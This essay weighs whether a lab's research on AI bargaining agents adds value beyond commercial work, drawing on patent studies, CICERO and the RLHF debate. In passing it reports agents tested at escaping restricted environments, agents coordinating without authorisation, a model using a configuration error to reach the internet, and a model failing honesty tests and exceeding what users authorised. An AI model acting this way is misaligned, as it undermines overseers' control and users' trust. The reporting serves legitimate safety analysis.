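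These results complicate the idea that companies will supply the cooperative ability the lab cares about. A firm that sells negotiating agents can charge for getting its users better prices, but those gains come at the other side's expense. The lab wants agents to fail less often when an acceptable deal exists, and a count of deals and prices does not show how many such deals they missed. The extra deals that Opus made may have created new gains from trade, or Opus users may have taken them from others in the market.

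The trial was also small and friendly. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and some asked their agents to be nice. Anthropic warns that agents working for corporations may face very different incentives and attempts to trick them into revealing information. Still, 46% of the participants said they would pay for such a service. Someone will probably offer it, but the trial doesn't show whether customers will trust it with a supply contract worth millions.

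### Teams of agents for one owner

A company that puts several agents on one task faces an easier problem than two companies whose agents must bargain with each other. The company's agents are instructed to pursue the same goal, and whatever they gain goes to the same owner. The main difficulties are dividing the work, passing on what each agent has learned and noticing mistakes. The company also has good reason to solve these problems itself, because it doesn't have to persuade a rival to adopt the solution.

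AI laboratories already sell and use teams of agents. Since 2025 Anthropic has offered a research feature in which a lead agent splits a question among several helpers that search at the same time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its own defences by telling teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several flaws that the company had not known about, as well as one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

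OpenAI also trained the agents behind the Hugging Face attack to work in a team, which is direct work on cooperative behaviour even if OpenAI never used the term. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the most capable systems now drive research progress inside frontier laboratories and that OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher. Such a project would plausibly need many agents working together, but progress in AI research does not show how much of the work teams of agents do.

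Cost has been an obstacle to using teams of agents, because each agent reads and writes its own text and the owner pays for all of it. Newer models reduce this cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with less text and at a lower price. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is roughly right, companies will find it easier to justify a team of agents where they now use one.

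METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had coordinated without authorisation. This suggests that coordination can arise without research or product work aimed at it, although the team training may have contributed.

### How commercial and charitable money compare

The Cooperative AI Foundation's initial $15 million came from a single donor, Macroscopic Ventures. Shoppers spent more than that through Stripe's Link agents in one long weekend, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. This difference in scale doesn't by itself show that charity cannot matter.

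Cotton-Barratt's formula uses the amount that others spend on the same problem. The $20 million that went through Link paid for goods, and a company's valuation is not a research budget, so neither figure gives that amount. eMarketer forecasts $1.44 billion in agent sales for 2026. If, purely for illustration, the makers of agents kept 2% of that as fees and spent a tenth of the fees on better bargaining, they would spend about $2.9 million a year. The foundation would spend about the same, $3 million a year, if it spread its first $15 million over five years.

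The illustration leaves out most of the commercial money that affects bargaining. Companies pay for general models with investors' money, long before they earn any fees, and Project Deal suggests that better general models also bargain better. Companies therefore probably spend far more than charities on work that helps agents get a good price. That may not be true of narrower problems, such as how an agent can make a promise that a rival's agent has reason to believe. The foundation's funding policy reflects this difference, since it favours improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer and gives less weight to problems that several groups are already racing to solve.

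### What the pauses of 2026 show

Commercial demand does not make every capability inevitable. In 2026 OpenAI more than once held back a product that customers were waiting for. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August after the attack on Hugging Face, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. In a related account, it said that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

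In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Later that month it cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI said the model did not stay well enough within what users had authorised, which is a serious fault in an agent that spends their money.

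None of these measures lasted long. OpenAI restarted its largest run at the end of August. On 1 October it resumed the training it had paused in September, after cutting off internet access and fixing the flaws that its teams of agents had found. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after scrapping the previous version.

In the model of the discount, such episodes mostly affect *D*, the lab's lead over industry. If an industry-wide pause delayed the commercial version by two months, the lab would be five months ahead instead of three. With *p* at 95% and a ten-year horizon, the counterfactual share would rise from 7.4% to about 9%. A pause at a single company would usually matter less, because its competitors could carry on.

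The pauses are therefore weak evidence against inevitability, but they show that companies sometimes change a product's form under pressure. OpenAI withheld one version because it took actions it wasn't authorized to take, then released another with stronger safeguards. A lab that published a less careful method during those weeks could not have claimed that industry was about to release the same thing. The pauses also had little to do with negotiation, since OpenAI's main concerns were cyberattacks and agents escaping their restrictions. Shoppers who are reluctant to use agents, and retailers that block them, may slow commercial bargaining more than any of these pauses did.

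### How likely is it that others would build each kind?

For protocols that let agents find each other, place orders and pay, *p* is close to 100%, because companies have already built several. A new project that offers the same functions would add little benefit or harm, and 99% is a reasonable figure for small improvements as well. *p* is lower for protocols that let agents of rival owners make conditional promises, because AP2 leaves room for them but does not supply them, and the companies behind it earn their money from completed purchases. A figure between 50% and 80% over ten years seems defensible. With a gain of three months, the counterfactual share would then be between 51% and 22%, which is too large to ignore.

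*Teams of agents* with one owner also justify a figure of about 99% for the general ability to divide and coordinate work. Companies sell these teams, use them in their own research and train models to work in them, and the owner captures the whole benefit. The evidence comes mostly from the companies themselves, so it is more reliable on whether the teams exist than on how well they work.

*Agents that buy or bargain* need a separate estimate for each activity. Agents that buy at a listed price already exist, so *p* is again about 99%, even though few people use them. The evidence for bargaining between agents is one week-long trial among colleagues and some procurement tools that negotiate with human suppliers. This evidence makes competent commercial bargaining likely within ten years, with *p* perhaps 85% to 95%, which gives a counterfactual share between about 17% and 7%. But those figures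 apply to agents that get good prices for their owners. The lab's method aims to make bargaining break down less often between parties that distrust each other, and nothing that companies had deployed by December 2026 justifies an equally high *p* for that.

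## Can outside research still speed up a field that industry funds?

The three-month value used so far for *D*, the lab's lead over industry, is only an illustration. The true lead could be a few days or several years.

### What shortens or lengthens the lead

Outside research speeds up a field less when it replaces work that companies would otherwise have funded, an effect economists call crowding out. After reading an outside lab's paper on bargaining, a company might cancel its own project on the topic and move the engineers to something else. The lab might also hire researchers who would have joined the company, so that total effort hardly grows.

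If a company is already close to the same discovery, an outside lab speeds up the field by only the weeks or months the company still needed. The gain is larger if the company would have kept the method secret, because its competitors would then have waited longer for it.

Computing power also limits how much outside research can speed up the field. Allan Dafoe, lead author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, he argues that many ideas in AI could not work until computing became cheap enough. After that, any doctoral student can try them, so the breakthrough is unlikely to come much later.

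For harms that come from use, *D* should therefore include only the time during which the method could have worked. Suppose the lab publishes its method in 2027, but the method needs a language model that nobody will have until 2029. If others would have discovered the method in 2028, the paper doesn't bring the method's use forward at all. If they would have discovered it in 2030, the paper brings its use forward by one year, not three.

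Other mechanisms lengthen the lead. A company has reason to keep a discovery to itself, whereas the lab's paper is free to every company at once. A benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) can matter as much as a method. If the lab published a test that counts how often agents miss a deal both sides would accept, companies might start competing on something they had never measured. The lab's students may also take jobs in industry and bring practical knowledge that the paper leaves out.

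Outside research probably speeds up a field most when it removes a bottleneck. Suppose a company needs three things before it can release a purchasing agent, and expects a payment system in 6 months, legal approval in 14 and a good bargaining method in 24. If an outside lab supplies the bargaining method today, the company can release the agent in month 14 instead of month 24. If the lab supplies the payment system instead, the release date doesn't change, however much the lab spent on it.

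### What economists have measured

The best evidence on crowding out comes from medicine. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Expert committees score the applications, and each institute funds them in rank order until its budget runs out. For applications close to the cut-off, getting funded is largely a matter of luck.

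Azoulay and colleagues looked at NIH grant applications within 25 places of the funding cut-off, where about half of a research area's applications could be expected to succeed. In some areas more succeeded, which gave those areas unexpected extra funding. The researchers then counted the private patents that drew on science related to each area, including patents that cited no NIH-funded work. If public money had only replaced private effort, this total would not have risen.

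It rose by 2.7 patents for every extra $10 million, or about one patent for every two or three grants. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 5.3. A simpler comparison, which doesn't rely on luck at the cut-off, gave a more precise figure of 3.2, but it is more open to the objection that the NIH may fund areas that are about to advance anyway.

More than half of the resulting patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant targeted. Assessing the lab's project only by its effect on purchasing agents could miss a similar share of its consequences.

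A citation in the study does not prove that the research helped, because firms cite articles partly for legal reasons. The count also combines patents that firms would never have filed without the research and patents that they only filed sooner because of it, which are very different results in the model of the discount.

Public research money also seems to attract private money. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) used data on industries across OECD countries and on individual French firms. Governments may support industries that are already growing, which would make public money look more effective than it is. To reduce this bias, the researchers used predicted changes in defence research, which should depend more on military needs than on an industry's commercial prospects. They found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led companies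 to spend 5% to 6% more of their own money on research. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The American think tank ITIF (2019) reported an estimate of 4.3% from a November 2019 draft. In *Fact of the Week* (2021), it calculated from a later draft that each dollar of American defence research adds 52 cents of private research. If the same ratio held for the lab's $500,000, companies would add $260,000. If others spend $10 million a year on the problem, Cotton-Barratt's formula would then give a lead of about 28 days instead of 18.

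That is a generous assumption, because defence ministries often pay companies directly to do research, whereas a charity that funds a university lab does not. Companies may also spend part of any increase on higher salaries for the same few experts, which would not produce much more research.

Studies of simultaneous discovery give more direct evidence on whether others would have found the same thing. Clancy reviews them in *How common is independent discovery?* and concludes that it is relatively common for ideas that people know will be important, and less common for other ideas. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, he tentatively estimates 2–3% for simultaneous scientific discoveries and perhaps 8% for the chance that someone reinvents a given invention within ten years, but warns that estimates for inventions vary greatly between studies.

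If the 8% rate applied to the lab's method, the method's counterfactual share would be more than 92%, and the colleague's argument would fail. But the rate is probably too low for something companies badly want. It may also be low partly because the first discovery became public, and people have little reason to reinvent what they can read about. And a company doesn't need the lab's exact method if a different one makes its agents just as good at bargaining. In another review, Clancy suggests that inventors may converge because only a small part of what is technically possible is useful, and because people, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead.

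These studies suggest that public or charitable research can make a difference even where companies are active, but they don't show whether that difference is a month or a decade. None of them gives a value for *D* in AI, and AI differs from medicine. A drug takes many years to reach patients, while an AI company may be able to use a new training method within months. The NIH also funded 28% of American medical research in 2008, a far larger share than charities fund in AI.

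### The Contract Net protocol and FIPA

In cooperative AI, outside research came long before the commercial products. In 1980 the computer scientist Reid Smith published the Contract Net protocol, which lets programs divide up work by a kind of auction. A manager program announces a task, other programs bid for it, and the manager awards it to the best bidder. From 1996, an industry and academic body called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) wrote standards for how agents communicate. These included a version of the Contract Net and a directory where agents could advertise their services.

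Google's Agent2Agent protocol resembles this work. Its agent cards do much the same job as entries in FIPA's directory, and one agent can hand a task to another. But when Google announced the protocol in 2025, it named web standards such as HTTP and JSON-RPC as its foundations, not FIPA's. The engineers may still have learned the older ideas from textbooks or colleagues, but that is conjecture, and they may have arrived at similar designs because they faced similar problems.

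If companies did largely pass over the older standards, it was probably because agents in 1996 could not do enough to make the standards worthwhile. FIPA's messages had to follow a strict format with a meaning fixed in advance, whereas a language model can read a request in plain English. The lead of almost thirty years was therefore worth little, as Dafoe's account of computing power would suggest. Publishing an abstract protocol long before anyone can use it seems unlikely to do much harm, but it may do little good for the same reason.

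### CICERO

CICERO, an AI system that Meta presented in November 2022, had a more visible connection to later products. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. A language model wrote its messages, and a planning component predicted the other players' moves and chose CICERO's own. In 40 online games, it ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

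Noam Brown, one of the lead researchers, moved to OpenAI in July 2023. He wrote at the time that he had spent years on reasoning and self-play in games such as poker and Diplomacy, and would now investigate how to make those methods truly general. He later contributed to o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 that reasons through a problem at length before answering.

Brown's statement is good evidence that experience with games contributed to research on general reasoning. CICERO's role is harder to establish. Brown often illustrates the value of longer thinking with his earlier work on poker, which involves no negotiation. OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training to show whether it used anything from CICERO's planner, and the two systems plan in quite different ways. Brown would plausibly have reached the same idea, and the same job, without working on Diplomacy.

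The case suggests that spillovers from cooperative AI research may improve other capabilities instead of cooperation. If CICERO sped up anything important, it probably did so through a person who took general lessons to another company, leading to a model that was better at mathematics and coding. The lab's before-and-after tests of its negotiating agents would not detect this kind of effect.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

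The closest precedent for this dispute is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the original model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Safety researchers at OpenAI helped develop the technique because they wanted AI systems to do what people intend. It was later used to train ChatGPT, probably the most influential AI product ever released.

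Paul Christiano, who led much of this work, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF was not very important to companies' income at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. As RLHF became more valuable, it also became more certain that others would have developed it anyway. He expected safety researchers to account for only a small part of progress in capabilities, because there were few of them and they were not trying to speed it up.

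Christiano estimated this effect in a footnote he added later, calling his numbers a wild guess. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Christiano also argued that delay may be worth less than it seems. If researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then reacted more abruptly when they noticed their mistake. Investment would have grown faster later, from a lower base, cancelling most of the benefit of slowing down. A commenter replied that people could use the extra time to agree not to rush. The value of the delay therefore depends on whether anyone would use it that way. Christiano thought that little was happening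 in 2018 to reduce AI risk, so a week gained then would have achieved little.

The strongest reply came from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and that ChatGPT's success led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also thought it significant that no rival AI company had set up RLHF in the time between the two releases, except Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. He put that gap at a year and a half, but it was almost two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

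However, DeepMind had presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT appeared. This is only weak evidence for Christiano's view that others would have used the technique, because Geoffrey Irving, who had led the team that applied RLHF to language models at OpenAI, was by then at DeepMind and helped build Sparrow. To show that RLHF would have appeared anyway, we would need an example of a company that developed it without OpenAI's papers or former staff.

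Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a convenient assistant that anyone could use, released when the public had not yet noticed how good language models were. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that the release of GPT-4 would probably have made the public notice soon afterwards.

Christiano's and Habryka's estimates moved closer together as they argued. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total AI investment by 2% to 5%, and guessed that holding it back would have delayed advanced AI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money went more directly into building general AI and the release set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Both guesses are about the release of ChatGPT. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies that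 RLHF sped up advanced AI by at least 4 to 8 weeks, before discounting for the chance that others would have developed it in time.

Soon after this exchange, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing, also known as Sydney, that insulted and threatened some of its users. Habryka took this as evidence that RLHF had mattered a great deal. He called the result commercially unviable, relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method after RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Sydney also searched the web, so users could plant text for it to find. Because of these other differences, comparing Sydney with ChatGPT can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

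Later events do not settle the dispute either. Most major AI companies adopted RLHF or something close to it after 2022, which shows that it was useful and in strong demand. But OpenAI had already published the method and shown that it could sell, so this adoption is little evidence of when the other companies would have invented it themselves. Companies have since found other ways to train models, for example on problems whose answers a computer can check, but those methods arrived too late to replace RLHF in 2022.

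Christiano conceded that he had expected more ambitious techniques, such as training models through debate, to start working on fairly small models, and that he had underestimated the size needed by a factor of about a hundred. The objection to RLHF research he found most compelling was that researchers could have waited for larger models and worked on other things in the meantime. For cooperative AI, this favours projects that today's models can support, or theory that doesn't depend on model size.

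One reader of Christiano's post objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had no net effect. Christiano replied that the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner and in a different way. He is right, and this applies to the harms too. 16 weeks is only 3% of a ten-year horizon, so a critic of RLHF can discount the harm very heavily and still think the remainder was serious.

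### Does better reliability only bring release forward?

A speed-up is less worrying if the product that arrives sooner is also safer. In 2020 Christiano discussed this with Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, in relation to research on keeping AI systems reliable in conditions that differ from their training. Critch thought such research would mostly make companies release products sooner. If companies release a product as soon as it reaches a certain level of reliability, better research lets them release it earlier, but it is no more reliable at release.

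Christiano thought companies were more likely to weigh several qualities together. In his example, they release a product when the sum of its reliability and speed reaches some threshold. A gain in reliability then lets them release a slower product, so part of the gain survives as better reliability. Critch answered that reliability dominates real decisions so strongly that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. He thought the research had little direct value for humanity's long-term future but considerable value as training for researchers, and he did not conclude that people should fear it.

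Suppose a company's purchasing agent currently breaks 4% of its agreements, the company halves this rate every year, and it will release the agent when the rate reaches 1%. Without the lab, the company can release the agent after two years. If the lab's method halves the rate immediately, it can release the agent after one year. On Critch's model, the lab's work brings the release forward by a year, but the agent still breaks 1% of its agreements when it is released.

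To illustrate Christiano's model, suppose the agent scores 40 points for reliability and 40 for speed, and each score rises by 10 points a year. The company will release the agent when the two scores total 100. The table shows what happens if the lab adds 10 points of reliability now.

| | Time until release | Reliability at release | Speed at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the lab | 12 months | 50 | 50 |
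| With the lab | 6 months | 55 | 45 |

Half of the lab's contribution brings the release forward, and the other half makes the released agent more reliable. If the company valued reliability more than speed, a larger share of the contribution would go toward an earlier release.

Both models cover only the day of release. If the company keeps improving the agent, the lab's contribution also makes it more reliable on every later date than it would have been without the lab. In the example of broken agreements, the rate two years from now is 0.5% with the lab and 1% without it. This benefit lasts as long as the lab's lead does, and it must be weighed against the harm of an earlier release. It disappears if the company uses the extra reliability to give the agent riskier jobs, such as signing larger contracts.

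The model that fits depends on whom the agent is trustworthy towards. In the survey Wahba reports, only 23% of adults trusted AI to handle transactions for them, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it exceeded what users had authorised. Loyalty to the user therefore looks like a condition for release, as Critch assumed, so research that improves this loyalty will probably bring deployment forward.

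In Project Deal, people hardly noticed when a stronger agent got the better of them, so a company can sell an agent that treats the other side badly. Research that makes agents more honest with strangers would then have little effect on the release date, and it would improve the product only if the company chose to use it. But if sellers began to demand proof of honesty before they dealt with an agent, this research could speed up deployment.

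### How much can anyone steer?

Dafoe's interview offers a broader reason to doubt that small projects matter. He argues that military and economic competition, rather than technology itself, forces societies to adopt powerful technologies, because those that do tend to outcompete those that refuse. Japan had limited its technology for centuries, but began to transform itself within fifteen years of the arrival of American steam warships in 1853. He also warns that history is not simply the sum of what people try to achieve. A push in one direction may meet an equal push back, much as a company may hire more engineers when a competitor pauses.

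However, the interview summary says that Dafoe does not regard this determinism as absolute. Broad patterns may be inevitable, but people have some influence over how a technology develops, who develops it and what they use it for first. Dafoe gives examples of design that shapes behaviour, such as the wide boulevards of Paris, which made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot, and the recommendation systems that influence public debate. He advises people to work where their efforts can have a lasting effect, and he has promoted cooperative AI for this reason.

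Dafoe suspects that people often exaggerate how much early choices determine a technology's later path. He thinks the cheaper or more practical option would usually have won anyway. If so, a feature in the lab's code may not last ten years, whether it is harmful or safer, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix safer defaults early.

But this doubt is strongest where one option is clearly better for its users. Two standards for conditional promises might cost companies about the same, even if only one let an agent commit to a threat. Competition would then have little effect on which one companies chose, and whichever standard came first might well last. Outside researchers probably have more influence over this kind of choice than over whether companies build agents that bargain.

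The evidence supports different values of *D* for the two parts of the lab's work. For getting a good price, a lead of a few weeks to a few months seems reasonable, because many companies are improving the general models on which bargaining depends. For promises between agents that distrust each other, a lead of two years is plausible because fewer people are working on the problem, though this is a judgement, not a measurement. With *p* at 65%, in the middle of the earlier range, increasing *D* from three months to two years raises the counterfactual share from about 37% to 48%.

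## Does the discount cancel the benefits as well?

The colleague who wants to publish has so far applied the discount only to harm. But if companies would soon have built agents that reach agreement more often anyway, as the colleague argues, then people would soon have had most of the paper's benefits without it.

To treat both sides alike, we need a counterfactual share for each. Let B be a project's gross benefit and C its gross harm, measured in the same units, and let s_B and s_C be their counterfactual shares. The project's net impact is then

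s_B × B − s_C × C.

Take a project with a gross benefit of 4 and a gross harm of 6:

| s_B | s_C | Added benefit | Added harm | Net impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 1 (no discount) | 4.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.6 | +1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.6 | −3.2 |

Discounting benefits and harms equally makes a project's net effect smaller but never changes its sign. If B were 6 and C were 4, equal shares of 0.1 would reduce the net benefit from 2 to 0.2, while the lab would still spend its full $500,000. A discount large enough to make the harm negligible may therefore also make the project a poor use of money.

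A project whose gross harm exceeds its gross benefit does good on balance only if s_C/s_B is less than B/C, which is two thirds in this example. The discount on the harm alone therefore doesn't determine whether the project does good. The project does good if s_C is 0.5 and s_B is 0.9, but does slight harm if s_C is only 0.07 and s_B is 0.1.

### Why equal shares are the natural starting point

In the simple model, the counterfactual share depends on the probability that others would build the method (*p*), the lab's lead (*D*) and the period over which the effects matter (*H*). When benefit and harm come from the same use of the same method, all three are usually the same for both. For example, if a company would otherwise have released a purchasing agent three months later, the agent's skill at finding deals and its skill at bluffing would both have arrived three months later. Anyone who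 claims that the shares differ has to explain which of these inputs differs, or why a few months matter more for the benefit than for the harm, or the reverse.

The same problem came up in the dispute over RLHF. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka recalled that people working on RLHF had told him their work was valuable because it would probably not have happened otherwise. They could not then also excuse its side effects by saying that someone else would have done it. Christiano was more consistent, since he granted that others would have developed RLHF and defended the value of having it sooner.

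### How others use the same premise

People who fund or plan safety research often start from the colleague's premise and reach a different conclusion. The Cooperative AI Foundation assesses research directions by three criteria:

- **Importance:** whether the research is likely to contribute much to the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI, for the benefit of all.
- **Neglectedness:** "Is this work likely to be done anyway?"
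- **Tractability:** whether the area lends itself especially well to progress.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) explains to applicants that, under the neglectedness criterion, the foundation tries to avoid funding work that would probably happen soon without its support. It admits that this is often hard to judge. The foundation would be unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results or patents, because such research can usually attract other money. So it could reject the negotiating method because of the same fact that the colleague gives as a reason to publish it.

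The neglectedness test selects for a high s_C as well as a high s_B, because if nobody else would have done a piece of research, nobody else would have caused its side effects either. The foundation therefore cannot use the discount to excuse the harms of a project that passes the test, and needs its separate policy of differential progress to deal with them.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the premise to argue against advancing general capabilities for the sake of safety. Some researchers say they cannot study some long-term safety problems until models get better at reasoning or finding the truth. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are already plenty of important, neglected problems to work on, whereas advancing general capabilities is "obviously not neglected". Safety researchers, they argue, can let the rest of the field improve those capabilities and then use the results. Some teams also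 believe that their good motives oblige them to build powerful AI before anyone else. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that such a team could reliably keep a large lead, and add that even if it did, spending more on safety research might reduce the risk further.

In terms of the formula, they claim that s_B is low for capability research, but they do not infer that its side effects can be ignored. They would advise the lab to wait for the next general model and study how it bargains, instead of training agents to get better prices. But waiting leaves less time between the arrival of a capability and its widespread use.

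### Critch's forecast for multi-agent learning

In 2020 Critch, who argued that better reliability mostly brings release forward, rated ten areas of AI research on how much each could help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. One area was multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and reward to deal with each other. He gave it 2 out of 10 for helpfulness. For neglect, where a higher score means less attention relative to need, he gave it 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 4 for 2020, and he forecast 0 for 2030. He called all his scores "entirely subjective".

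Critch gave the research a low helpfulness score mainly because he thought it would most likely help companies deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines that might endanger society. He expected the field to keep growing because agents that learn against each other provide a useful series of training tasks for learning algorithms. But he gave it 6 out of 10 for educational value because it lets researchers see for themselves how hard it is to make groups of agents behave well.

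He made a partial exception for research on cooperation between competing agents that different parties have trained separately. Such work might prevent destructive conflicts between fleets of agents. But he warned that it could also help machines cooperate or collude at people's expense, until people gradually lost their influence.

If Critch was right about how helpful and how neglected this research is, one more paper on coordinating a company's agents would do little harm, because companies would have had fleets of agents anyway. But this gives the colleague no reason to write the paper, since its benefit is small and others could just as easily provide it.

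Critch's forecast looks largely right so far for agents with a single owner. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, most multi-agent systems in use today are teams that one actor directs. This is not an exact test of his forecast, because he scored a research method, and a team of language models can divide up a task by exchanging plain text without any multi-agent training.

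For agents with different owners, a neglect score of zero looks too low. According to the call, such systems are only beginning to emerge, and market forces will probably solve some of their safety problems but not others. Applicants are asked what market, coordination or incentive failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem they want to study. Funders tend to see gaps they could fill, so this is not independent evidence of neglect. But Google DeepMind and Google's charitable arm are among the partners, and Google would have less reason to support outside research on these problems if it expected its own product teams to solve them soon.

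### When benefit and harm come from different parts

The colleague's best reply is that a project usually has more than one part. Suppose the lab plans to release a training method and a public test of how often agents miss deals that both sides would accept and how often they make threats. Companies would soon have built something like the method anyway, but they have little reason to publish such a test. The table uses invented numbers to divide the earlier totals of 4 and 6 between the method and the test.

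| Part | Gross benefit | Gross harm | Share for both | Net impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | 1 | 5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Public test | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| Whole project | 4 | 6 | – | +0.8 |

Benefit and harm have the same share within each part of the project but different shares overall, because most of the benefit comes from the test and most of the harm from the method. Overall, s_B is about 0.48 and s_C is about 0.18. Because s_C/s_B is well below two thirds, the project does good on balance even though its gross harm is larger than its gross benefit.

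However, the same table shows that the lab would do better to release the test alone, which has a net impact of 1.2, compared with 0.8 for the full project. The discount makes the method less harmful but doesn't give anyone a reason to publish it. To justify publishing the method, the lab would need to show that the two parts depend on each other. Perhaps few developers would use the test until someone had shown that training can improve an agent's score on it. If the test alone had only half its benefit, its net impact would be 0.3, and releasing the full project would be better.

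The Cooperative AI Foundation encourages this kind of separation. In its call for research on cooperation-relevant capabilities, it says it is particularly likely to fund definitions and metrics that distinguish desirable uses of a capability from undesirable ones. Following Tilli's advice in *Cooperative AI* would also mean favouring the test over the method.

Benefits and harms are harder to separate in the lab's work on promises between agents that distrust each other. If the earlier estimate of 48% is right, almost half of the benefit depends on the lab. If the same method also lets an agent commit to a threat, almost half of the resulting harm does too. The colleague's discount is weakest here because companies are least likely to supply this part of the project. The lab would have to reduce the harm itself, for instance by designing promises that take effect only when both parties consent.

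### When a short lead matters more for safety

A project can also have unequal shares if arriving early matters a great deal for safety but very little for capability. Getting a better bargaining method three months sooner gives a company three extra months of use, while a safeguard that arrives three months sooner may be in time to affect a decision that people won't revisit for years.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give the early Internet as an example. Its designers built many of the protocols without security in mind, and users still face security problems as a result. They also cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. That figure is old and comes from a study of aircraft acquisition, so it may not apply to software that companies update every week. It probably applies better to protocols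 that many firms share, because no firm can change them alone.

Critch describes a political version of the same effect. Companies can more easily claim that nobody could meet a public demand when the necessary techniques are ten years of research away than when they are one year away. Research can therefore help a rule pass before any company adopts the results. He considers this the most important thing computer scientists can do to reduce extinction-level risks, provided they do not exaggerate how complete their solutions are. A test for collusion between agents might have this effect if regulators were already considering whether to require one.

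*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) offers a related reason. It models when to limit the growth of a risky technology, with an optional assumption that harms become harder to mitigate once the technology operates at a large scale. If this holds for negotiating agents, a safeguard is worth more while few of them are in use. But a method that persuades companies to release more agents then also does extra harm, because it brings the large scale closer.

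How much a lead raises s_B depends on when the decision is made. Suppose an industry body will choose a standard for agents' promises once in the next ten years, and will include a safeguard only if one already exists. The lab has a safeguard ready now. There is a 95% chance that others would have one in three months, and a 5% chance that nobody else would build one within the decade. If the body is equally likely to choose at any time, the lab's lead matters in only 2.5% of the cases where others would build the safeguard. That makes s_B 7.4%, the same share that the simple model gives for harm.

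If there is an even chance that the body will choose within the next three months, s_B rises to about 53%. If the project's whole benefit of 4 depended on this choice and s_C stayed at 7.4%, the net impact would rise from about −0.15 to +1.7. The claim that being early matters for safety therefore holds only if a decision is likely to fall within the lead and the harmful side of the project is not part of that decision. If the body might adopt the lab's code along with a feature for making threats, s_C rises too.

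### What evidence would establish a difference?

The lab would need evidence that its benefit exceeds what general progress would have delivered. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it was trained on. More accurate image classifiers also tend to detect anomalies better, so a method that only raises accuracy can improve a model's anomaly detection score without making the model safer than it would have become by default. For bargaining, the lab could count missed deals across a range of general models and see how quickly the number falls as the models get stronger. Only an improvement beyond that trend supports a high s_B.

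The lab would also need to know who else might do the beneficial part, including companies and other charities. Companies' products and job advertisements are some guide to their plans, though a company may work on a problem in secret. The 2026 funding call includes work on testing protocols for identity, reputation and commitment, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. If other grantees take up that work, part of the lab's benefit would come without the lab, even if no company were interested.

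Evidence of neglect can be a reason to lower the estimate of B. If companies would not build a safeguard because their customers won't pay for it, they may also ignore it once the lab publishes it. The project with s_B at 0.6 and s_C at 0.1 had a net impact of +1.8. If its benefit of 4 depends on companies adopting the safeguard, and the chance of that is one in four, the expected gross benefit is only 1. The added benefit is then 0.6, which equals the added harm, so the net impact is zero. The lab should therefore look for something that companies would not develop themselves but would use if it were free, or that a regulator or large customer might require.

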